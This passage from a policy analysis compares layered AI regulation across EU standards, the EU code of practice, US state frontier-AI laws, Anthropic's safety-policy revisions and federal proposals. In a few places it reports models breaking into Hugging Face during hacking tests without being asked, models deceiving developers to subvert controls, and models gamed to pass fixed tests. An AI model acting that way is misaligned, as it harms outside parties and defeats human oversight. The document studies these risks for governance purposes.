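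The FAA made the opposite choice for small aeroplanes. It put its objectives into force before the standards were ready, which caused confusion for early applicants. The EU avoided that confusion but left the public without the new protection for longer. Either way, slow standards hold back the binding rules. This seriously weakens the claim that layering lets the rules keep up with technology, because in this case the non-binding standards took longer than the legislation. Parliament and the Council took about eight months to amend the Act, while the standards bodies had already spent more than three years on the request for standards.

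The new dates are fixed and do not depend on when the standards are ready. The Commission had proposed to start the duties once it confirmed that enough support was available, with the later dates as a final limit. Fixed dates give companies certainty and prevent anyone from delaying the duties by prolonging work on a standard. The law calls for the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time, but it does not guarantee that the standards bodies will finish the standards by then. The law also adds to those bodies' workload, because it requires the Commission to request further documents to help companies comply with the AI Act and product-safety laws together.

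The code avoided this outcome for several reasons. It covered only a few companies and four main risks, and thirteen experts chosen by the AI Office drafted it, so the text did not need the agreement of national delegations. The Act also set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code. If it was not ready or not adequate by 2 August, Article 56 allowed the Commission to impose common rules instead. This credible threat may have encouraged everyone to finish, although the Commission had a fallback for the standards too.

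### Industry influence on the code

According to the European Commission, more than 1,400 people from industry, academia, civil society, copyright holders and member states took part in the drafting process. They sent over 1,600 written submissions and attended 40 workshops over three rounds of consultation.

Participants did not have equal access to the drafting process. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) mentions separate workshops for model providers. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and the German organisation LobbyControl criticised these workshops in an April 2025 report. They argued that providers could discuss the text directly with the chairs, while most other participants were limited to large online meetings with few opportunities to speak.

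Members of the European Parliament, including Benifei and Axel Voss, alleged that the Commission had allowed material on public transparency to be removed at the last minute and provisions on risk assessment and mitigation to be weakened. In a letter quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, they asked why most providers had "reportedly received the full text of the final draft" when Parliament had not been consulted on such significant changes. The final code requires a signatory to publish a summary of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, which gives companies considerable room to decide that publication is unnecessary.

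The third draft had also dropped the key performance indicators that earlier drafts attached to the commitments. The indicators would have made it easier to check whether a company was keeping its commitments, but they could also have tied everyone to measures that soon became outdated. Their removal is therefore not in itself evidence of capture.

The chairs and vice-chairs, who described themselves as independent experts, defended the code. They said they had incorporated feedback from providers, civil society and other specialists over several rounds, and acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and challenging legal constraints. They called the safety chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. They were judging their own work, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test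 and secure their models.

Industry did not get everything it wanted. Meta refused to sign the code, and CCIA Europe, a trade association for large technology companies, complained that the final version was too burdensome. There is good evidence that providers had better access than others and that some provisions became weaker. It is less clear how far the access caused the changes, since the drafters also had to stay within the Act and needed companies to sign. The providers that signed now meet in a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the code. The taskforce publishes its rules and membership list, so outsiders can at least see who takes part.

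### Industry influence on the standards

In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory examined the membership of JTC 21 and found that 55% of the 143 members it identified worked for companies or consultancies, while 9% came from civil society. American technology companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google, had several representatives. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that companies were writing the rules for their own products, and that standards committees were a poor place to settle questions about fundamental rights.

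These figures show an imbalance in who does the work, but not what it changed in the text. Counting by employer also treats a small European medical-device company and Google as if they had the same interests. Comparing successive drafts with each side's proposals would provide much stronger evidence.

The standards bodies base their case on their procedure. The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards organisations, and their delegations vote, not individual companies. They are supposed to reach consensus, and they hold a public consultation on each draft. Recognised organisations representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment can take part but not vote. The AI Act also calls for participants to seek a balanced representation of interests. But these safeguards work only for people who can afford to attend, because the work is unpaid and takes years. A large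 company can assign an employee to it, while a consumer group may have only one person to cover all the committees it follows.

The Commission makes the final decision, because it can refuse to publish the reference to a standard that does not meet the law's requirements. Refusing is harder when the standard is already late and companies are waiting for it.

### Who can read the standards

European standards bodies normally sell their documents, which helps pay for their work. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety. The Commission refused, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

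The Court of Justice overturned that judgment on 5 March 2024. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing these four. Citizens need to know what the law requires and to be able to check whether a product complies with it. The Court acknowledged that standards are usually voluntary, but the presumption makes them hard to avoid because proving compliance another way adds cost and administrative difficulty. Abbott Aerospace had made much the same argument to the FAA about ASTM's standards becoming "de facto law".

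The Court's ruling concerned access to documents held by the Commission. It did not abolish copyright in standards or order the standards bodies to publish everything free of charge. But its reasoning would apply strongly to the AI standards once the Commission publishes references to them. Without free access, a job applicant rejected by an automated system would have to buy several documents to find out how the system's maker was supposed to test for bias. The code of practice avoids this problem because anyone can download it for free.

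## American state laws and federal proposals for frontier AI

The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act, but California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI. According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, these laws have in effect set a national standard because the leading developers operate nationwide.

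Like the AI Act, the three state laws don't specify technical methods. The EU had independent experts write a code that any provider could follow, while the states have each developer write its own.

### What the statutes require

California acted first, enacting SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a safety framework that addresses ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of models the company uses internally. The developer must obey its own framework and review it at least once a year. Within 30 days of making a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification.

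SB 53 lets each company choose its own tests and thresholds, as long as it publishes and follows them. One company could comply by having biologists spend months checking whether its model could help a novice make a pathogen, and another by giving its model a multiple-choice exam and treating it as dangerous only if it gets a high score.

SB 53 comes closest to a safety objective in its definition of "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. These thresholds determine which harms the developer's framework has to cover, but unlike the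 airliner rule's "extremely improbable", they don't limit how likely those harms may be. The developer therefore decides much of the safety objective, as well as how to meet it.

New York and Illinois copied most of this text. The table draws on the statutes, including the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually known as SB 315.

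| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audit |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Same | Same |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
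| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Who can change the definitions | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Legislature, with yearly advice from a new state office from 2028 | Legislature, with yearly advice from the emergency management agency from 2029 |

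New York's legislature originally passed a tougher version of the RAISE Act. The governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments, which became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Under the original version, the state could have fined a developer $10 million for its first violation, ten times the present limit, and $30 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties. The EU's AI Act would allow a fine of €15 million for the same company.

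The reporting deadlines apply to few events because the state laws define critical incidents narrowly. The theft of a model or a loss of control over it counts only if it results in death or injury. Deception by a model counts only if the model uses it to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The state definitions would probably not cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, unless the models deceived OpenAI in this way.

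All three laws refer loosely to outside standards. California and Illinois require the developer to describe how it "approaches" incorporating national and international standards and industry best practice. New York requires a detailed description of how the developer "handles" this. The FAA accepts particular editions of ASTM standards, but none of the three laws requires an official to identify which standards are good enough. A developer could presumably satisfy this requirement by explaining that it found no suitable standard.

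State laws on frontier AI lack aviation's layer of compliance guidance and approval. No state official has to publish acceptable methods of compliance or approve a developer's methods before it releases a model.

### What state officials can change

None of the three laws lets an official change the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which may already be out of date. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that training computation was becoming a poor measure of danger. OpenAI's small model o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, partly because it could use more computing power to work out each answer.

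Later developments support their argument. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. A company that has trained one model above that threshold remains a frontier developer, but state law doesn't require it to publish a transparency report for a new model below the threshold.

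Even measuring the computation is hard. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing power used to generate artificial training data, or to repeat part of a training run that failed. Two states with the same threshold could answer differently, so a model might fall under the law in one state but not in the other. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that having a regulator update the threshold would solve the problem, since it would still measure the wrong thing. They would rather regulate companies by a characteristic such as annual spending on AI research. The states' revenue test partly follows this approach, but it applies only to companies that have also crossed the computing threshold.

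New York gives its officials the most room to add detail. Section 1429 lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services adopt regulations to implement the Act, and specifically allows it to consider extra reporting and publication requirements. The office could therefore require developers to describe their tests more fully. Its authority to require a particular test would be weaker, because the Act never requires a developer's safeguards to be adequate.

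The statutes do contain one small mechanism that resembles an accepted method. In California and New York, officials may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting if it is roughly as strict as the state's own requirements, or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal text, and the state will treat it as compliant to the extent that it does. After that declaration, breaking the federal text also violates state law. A non-binding document can therefore become binding on a company that chooses it, much as a certification specification binds a particular aircraft manufacturer. Illinois has a broader version, but it can designate only a federal regime that also requires independent audits.

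### The Illinois audit

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier-model safety and must have access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.

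The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

An audit like this can catch a company that never runs a test it promised, but it is much less useful when a company promises a weak test and runs it, because the auditor has no outside standard for judging the method. The company with the multiple-choice exam in the earlier example could pass. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, and the law does not limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client or require companies to change auditors.

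### Anthropic rewrites its own framework

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, a voluntary framework that required stronger safeguards as models reached higher capability levels. Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and dropped the commitment to pause.

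Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the new policy:

1. It often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.
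2. The federal government had moved slowly on AI safety and had shifted its attention to competitiveness and growth.
3. One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. RAND, a research organisation, had found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

An executive also told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

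Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes safety goals, which it calls public targets rather than "hard commitments". It also publishes detailed risk reports every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances, but in February Anthropic's models did not yet require a review.

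The blogger Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any laboratory's safety pledges worthless. If Anthropic could not keep such a commitment, they had little reason to expect its competitors to do so.

The third reason is a weak justification for dropping the pledge, because the pledge was meant for cases where Anthropic couldn't provide adequate safeguards. Competition explains the decision better. A company that pauses while others continue loses influence, and the public may be no safer. This favors rules that bind every developer, though a regulator writing them would also face Anthropic's first problem, that nobody could say with confidence which models were dangerous.

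Anthropic has kept revising the policy. It lists version 3.1 on 2 April, 3.2 on 29 April and 3.3 on 26 May, which makes four versions in 13 weeks. The FAA takes far longer to accept new standards for small aeroplanes. A developer that writes its own method can update it as the technology changes, but nothing outside the company prevents a revision from lowering the level of safety.

The state laws would not have prevented Anthropic from deleting the pledge either. Anthropic meets their requirements partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Even if the pledge had been in that document, Anthropic could lawfully have deleted it by publishing the new text and a justification within 30 days. California's attorney general can sue a company for breaking its framework, but not simply for weakening it.

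### Standards set by the federal government

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants Congress to require frontier AI developers to have adequate safety practices. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argued that no existing law or proposal did so. ARI also accused each of the three leading developers of walking back or working around its own commitments over the previous two years.

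The federal government was already intervening without such a law. According to ARI, in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI called this a de facto licensing scheme. Like aviation's special conditions, it dealt with one product at a time, but an aircraft manufacturer knows which binding objective a special condition has to serve. ARI complained that the administration had not specified its criteria, so developers could not know what evidence would satisfy it.

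The Senate Commerce Committee was planning to consider frontier AI legislation that summer, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for a federal law. ARI released its own in August 2026. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a cycle:

1. Each covered developer publishes a framework. It explains how the developer tests for five kinds of risk and why those tests are sufficient, what results would trigger safeguards, and when it would notify the government.
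2. A federal regulator reviews the frameworks and sets minimum standards for all of them. It draws on the developers' practices, independent research, earlier inspections, and analysis from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
3. Government examiners check whether each developer follows its framework and whether the framework meets the standards.
4. The regulator uses what it has learned to revise the standards in the next cycle.

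The five risks are weapons of mass destruction and explosives, hacking, the automation of AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Congress would write them into the statute, and the regulator could add to the list but not shorten it. The law would cover developers that have started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Unlike state officials, the regulator could adjust the computing threshold and would eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities.

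ARI would have CAISI provide technical advice while the regulator makes the binding decisions. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which created it in June 2025 by renaming the US AI Safety Institute. Its original job was to arrange voluntary testing with companies and help develop voluntary standards. The FAA similarly takes advice from outside technical committees, but CAISI's experts would work for the government.

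ARI's standards would be binding, unlike FAA circulars. Developers could still choose their own methods above the minimum, so their flexibility would depend on how detailed the regulator made the standards. ARI would allow technical requirements to be relaxed as safety research advances, provided that the margin of safety never fell below that of the previous cycle. This principle is good but could be hard to apply. If a company replaces human testers with an automated system, the regulator has to judge whether the two are equally safe, and there is no common measure for that yet.

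The blueprint also gives no length for the cycle. A one-year cycle might be fast enough for most changes in testing, but DO-178C has gone almost 15 years without a new edition. For sudden dangers, ARI proposes an emergency power that would let senior officials immediately halt a model's development or use. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

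### Private verifiers

ARI distinguishes compliance assurance, which checks whether a developer follows its framework, from adequacy assurance, which checks whether the framework is good enough. The Illinois audit does not separate the two clearly. ARI would eventually let private verifiers help with compliance assurance but would always keep adequacy assurance with the government.

The government would at first do all the examinations, because ARI sees no healthy market for independent verification today. Once the regulator certified that enough accredited verifiers existed for a type of risk, the developer would choose one to work alongside the government's examiners. In the final phase, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another. The government would still do some examinations itself so that its staff kept their skills and could check the verifiers'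 work.

Developers would pay fees into a fund run by the regulator, and ARI would cap the share of a verifier's income that comes from one developer. It would also rotate verifiers and restrict job moves between examiners and the companies they examine. These rules are stricter than those in Illinois, and they directly address the kind of pressure that Boeing's delegated engineers reported.

The plan depends on the government hiring enough experts at the start, when it would have no private help. ARI calls for dedicated funding and special hiring powers but does not estimate how many staff the government would need. The EU's experience suggests that hiring could be the hardest part of the plan.

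Other proposals give private groups more influence over the standards. Brundage, in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, also prefers a federal law that fines developers for breaking specific standards, but thinks an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum might help standards evolve alongside daily practice. Brundage would add pressure from insurers, investors and government purchasers, because several independent sources of pressure are harder to capture than one. ARI insists that "input is different from authorship" and would let industry advise on the standards but not write them.

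### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

In November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed federal restrictions on all frontier developers. His essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. Under the proposal, the government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

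The plan would go beyond the state laws by letting officials intervene before a dangerous model exists. It also fits Anthropic's stated reason for abandoning its own pledge, since competitors would have to slow down too. Congress should probably leave the length of the waiting period to a regulator. If AI research speeds up, 60 days could be enough for several generations of tests, or far too little to understand what a model had done.

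David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, "AI leaders beg", December 2026). Established companies can gain from regulation if smaller competitors can't afford to comply, and they may have more influence over a regulator that depends on their expertise. In September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had all backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. They could have done so because they saw the same danger despite their competing interests, or because they thought it would benefit established companies like theirs.

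One reply is that developers have more control under the state laws than they would under Amodei's plan. They write their own frameworks, decide what counts as adequate and can revise that decision. A regulator that could reject their methods would reduce that control, even if the companies had asked for such a regulator. Limiting the law to developers with very large budgets would also exempt most new competitors, although a start-up that grew quickly would eventually face the full cost of compliance.

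Neither reply fully answers Sacks's objection. It would be strongest if the final law let the leading companies draft the tests or required evidence that only they could produce. The regulator would weaken the objection by writing the standards independently, publishing its reasons and giving newcomers a practical way to propose other methods.

### What federal law allows

If Congress created an AI agency, the agency would need binding requirements to enforce as well as guidance. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency normally has to publish a proposal and consider public comments before it makes a binding rule. It can issue interpretations and policy statements without this process, but they do not have the force of law, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). Courts have struck down guidance that an agency treated as compulsory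 in practice. An AI regulator could publish a recommended test for hacking ability within weeks, but to fine a company that used a different test, it would have to prove that the company had broken a binding requirement.

That requirement must also make clear who decides what it means. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the 40-year-old *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges now decide for themselves which reading is best, though they may find the agency's view persuasive.

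If Congress required developers to keep catastrophic risks "adequately" low and said nothing more, and the regulator fined a company for relying on a multiple-choice exam, a court would decide what "adequately" meant. Different courts might reach different answers. Under *Loper Bright*, however, Congress can still give an agency the power to define a term or fill in details. If the statute told the regulator to define adequate safeguards by rule, and listed the factors to consider, a court would check that the regulator had stayed within its powers and reasoned sensibly. Courts also still defer to an agency's factual findings, such as whether a test reliably detects a dangerous ability.

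A statute would need especially clear wording to give a federal agency the power to block training. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. A general duty to promote AI safety would probably not give an agency the authority to stop a multibillion-dollar training run.

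Private bodies face tighter limits. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later it upheld a scheme in which producers proposed minimum prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them.

A more recent dispute over horse racing shows why that power to change a private proposal matters. In November 2022 a federal appeals court struck down a law under which a private authority wrote the sport's safety rules and the Federal Trade Commission could only check that they were consistent with the statute. Congress amended the law the next month to let the Commission modify the rules, and another appeals court upheld the new version in 2023. Litigation over the authority's enforcement powers continued.

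In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court again allowed a government agency to use a private company's help because the agency made the final decisions. ARI's private verifiers would fit this pattern fairly well because they could not make rules or impose penalties, and the government would decide whether a developer's framework was adequate.

When a federal agency incorporates a consensus standard into a binding regulation, it incorporates only the edition it has approved. It cannot require companies to follow whatever edition a private committee publishes next. If the agency instead recognises standards as accepted methods of compliance, it does not have to amend the regulation for each new edition, but it still has to review each one.

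*Loper Bright* concerns federal agencies. State courts apply their own law to state regulators, including New York's new office.

### What a statute would need to contain

A federal law that layered binding objectives over revisable methods would have the best chance of surviving a challenge if Congress included the following:

- a binding objective that names the harms developers must prevent and gives a test for how much risk is acceptable, so that a regulator has something to enforce when a company rejects the published methods
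- express authority for a named agency to define the important terms, adjust the coverage threshold and set minimum standards by rule, with a list of factors to consider
- a power to recognise accepted methods, together with a presumption of compliance for developers that follow them and a procedure for withdrawing a method that proves unsafe
- a right for developers to propose alternative methods, with the burden of proof on the developer and a deadline for the agency's answer
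- a rule that private bodies may propose standards and check compliance, while the agency can change or reject their work and makes every binding decision
- a specific power to stop training or release, with a standard of evidence and quick access to a court

ARI's blueprint contains most of these elements, but not the presumption of compliance. It rejects any "safe harbor" from liability under other laws, but Congress could treat a company that follows an accepted method as meeting the federal safety rule and still let injured people sue it. Congress could adapt the wording from the states' provisions on federal incident reporting, which already deem a developer compliant if it follows a designated document.

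Congress should also set deadlines for reviewing the accepted methods. Federal courts can order an agency to take a specific action that it has unlawfully withheld, but they have much less basis for ordering it to update guidance when no law requires an update. If the regulator missed a statutory deadline and left an obsolete test in place, a developer or safety group that could show the delay harmed it could sue. The court could order the regulator to complete the review, but could not tell it which test to choose.

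## Whether layered rules could keep pace with frontier AI

A statutory deadline can force a regulator to review an accepted method, but the review achieves little if advances in AI make the replacement obsolete before the regulator adopts it. Whether the rules can keep pace depends largely on how detailed they are and who writes the detail. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to decide both.

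### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues place each requirement on a scale. At one end are principles such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", which resemble aviation's binding objectives. At the other end are rules that prescribe a particular action, such as testing a model with a named protocol. They use four questions to decide how specific a requirement should be at most:

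- How well do people understand the risk, including the chain of events that would lead to harm?
- Is it clear which actions would reduce it?
- How important is legal certainty compared with other aims?
- How closely do the companies' incentives match the public interest?

Who should write the detail also depends on each body's expertise, how easily it can update its text, whose interests it serves, and whether a higher body can supervise it. Schuett and colleagues warn that standards committees can also be slow when they need consensus. The joint aviation standard for machine learning, now in its seventh year of development, supports this warning.

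They apply the questions to nine safety practices that the UK government listed in 2023:

| Practice | How specific for now | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks with capability thresholds | Abstract | Experts disagree about which safeguards are adequate |
| Dangerous-capability tests and adversarial testing | Abstract | The science is young and changes quickly |
| Reporting to government and the public | Quite specific | It is fairly clear what to ask for, and companies have reasons to withhold it |
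| Security, including protection against model theft | In between | National security experts know a lot, but attacks on AI systems are still changing |
| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for AI flaws | Software companies already have good schemes |
| Labels for AI-generated material | Rather specific, except for newer problems | Other fields have standards to adapt |
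| Research on AI risks | Abstract | Researchers disagree about priorities |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Quite abstract | The best techniques will probably change |
| Checks on training data | Quite abstract | Nobody knows all the ways that data can create risks |

Schuett and colleagues would keep the requirements for testing abstract, even in voluntary standards. A tester has to draw out everything a model can do, for example by giving it tools or rewording the instructions, and the developer's own staff usually know best how to do this. Aviation combines a general objective with very detailed accepted methods. Schuett and colleagues would keep the objective but replace much of the detail with close supervision.

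That supervision would be intensive. Regulators would have the power to investigate and correct developers' practices, and might station staff permanently in their offices. Independent testers would check developers' claims. Governments would urgently build up expertise, and the requirements would become more specific as good practice emerged.

The argument depends on the assumption that judging a company's safety measures is much easier than prescribing them. This is plausible, but the MCAS case showed that regulators still need enough capable supervisors to judge those measures well. Without them, developers would largely regulate themselves under a principles-based regime.

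### The case for specific rules now

Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be preferable if adequate safety measures already existed, people outside the companies could improve those measures, and legal certainty was a priority. A government could then specify permitted training procedures, ban certain capabilities or limit computing power.

The main practical argument for rules is that they are easier to enforce. An inspector needs only modest expertise to check whether a company isolated a computer from the internet, but much more to judge whether the company reduced risk to an "acceptable level". Competition also gives developers reasons to interpret a vague duty in their own favor.

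The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 suggests two suitable rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened isolation, network access and permissions after an unreleased model reached outside systems during hacking tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November, the company's frontier training ran without live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A regulator could require every frontier developer to isolate hacking tests and have a working way to halt them. These rules don't depend on a particular test of the model, so they are unlikely to become outdated quickly.

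Companies can also game rules. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel scandal, in which its cars recognised emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. A regulator that relies on one fixed test for hacking ability would encourage developers to train their models for that test.

### The case against regulating models

Some people would rather regulate uses of AI than the models themselves. A model that finds software flaws can help criminals exploit them or help engineers fix them. On this view, the law should punish the criminals and regulate particular uses, such as medical diagnosis. Restricting the model would deprive defenders of a useful tool, while developers in other countries might carry on. Compliance costs could also protect the largest companies from competition.

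Good evidence supports the point about defenders. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra found two previously unknown flaws during OpenAI's tests, and that OpenAI was disclosing them to the software's maintainers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model, launched in November specifically for security teams, that finds exploitable flaws and develops fixes.

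But regulating uses works only if there is a user to regulate. In the Hugging Face case, the models broke in while their developer was testing them, and no customer had asked them to. Punishment afterwards is also a poor remedy for harm on the scale that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent. The objection is a better argument against banning capabilities than against requiring safeguards proportionate to them.

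### How quickly methods change, and how quickly tests expire

The aviation and EU cases provide a rough comparison with the pace of AI:

| What changed | Time |
|---|---|
| FAA circular on airliner safety assessment, 1988 to 2024 | 36 years |
| DO-178B to DO-178C | 19 years |
| Joint aviation standard for machine learning, start to current target | At least 7 years |
| EU standards for high-risk AI, request to hoped-for completion | More than 3½ years |
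| EASA's concept paper on AI, first edition to second | 27 months |
| EU code of practice, maximum interval between planned reviews | 2 years |
| FAA acceptance of small-aeroplane standards, average interval | 20 months |
| FAA and Collins agreement on one neural network | Just over a year |
| Amendment of the EU AI Act, proposal to law | 8 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, from under 1% to 70.3% | 8 months |
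| Four versions of Anthropic's safety framework | 13 weeks |

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all its environments, while frontier models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's paper "ARC-AGI-3". In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb". In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had reported a score of 99.9% for the previous model.

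If a safety test stayed informative for eight months and a regulator adopted a new one every 20 months, the official test would be out of date for 12 of every 20 months, or 60% of the time. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that each test is new when the regulator adopts it. A test as short-lived as ARC-AGI-3 could stop being informative before the regulator approved it.

ARC-AGI-3 does not measure danger, and some safety tests will last longer. But OpenAI has also had to retire safety tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, records that the company dropped two tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models scored so close to the maximum that the tests no longer revealed much.

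If regulators set a limit of 80%, GPT-6.2 Astra's two November scores would put it below the limit on one setup and above it on the other. An accepted method would therefore have to specify the software around the model as well as the questions.

Given these dates, layered rules could keep pace only if the regulator did not rely on publishing particular tests. It could instead decide cases individually, as the FAA does in issue papers, or require state-of-the-art methods, as the EU code does. Both are much faster than revising a general standard, but they need more judgement from officials.

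### A hacking rule, from objective to method

Congress could require a model's safeguards to keep pace with its hacking ability. OpenAI has made a similar commitment voluntarily. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. A model reaches that level in hacking if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

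The regulator might begin with a fixed test, ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Its guidance could accept ordinary safeguards for any model that scored below 80%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI previewed in June 2026, scored 78.5%, so with ordinary safeguards it would have been presumed compliant. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% about ten weeks later, according to OpenAI.

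The test would have worked once, by showing that Astra needed stronger safeguards. After that, every more capable model would get the same score, so the regulator could not tell which of them needed even stronger safeguards. On ExploitGym, a harder test of the same kind, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%, so scores can still rise, though perhaps not for long.

The models may also have seen the flaws used in ExploitBench during training, so OpenAI built another version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. A regulator could similarly specify how to build the test, for example from serious flaws disclosed in the previous three months, and let the questions change. This method would last longer than any fixed set of questions, though models could still saturate the test.

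A developer whose model had become too capable for the test could propose a staged release, giving defenders access first. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in hacking ability, and gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. In June "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?", a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

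If competitors had followed the trend, defenders would have had about seven months to repair flaws before other models could exploit them as well. But Anthropic itself shortened that period on 9 June, when it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The model's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic explained in "Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5". Under the imagined law, Anthropic would have had to show that two months of repairs and the new safeguards were enough.

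The burden of proof would move as follows:

| Stage | What the developer must show | What the regulator must do |
|---|---|---|
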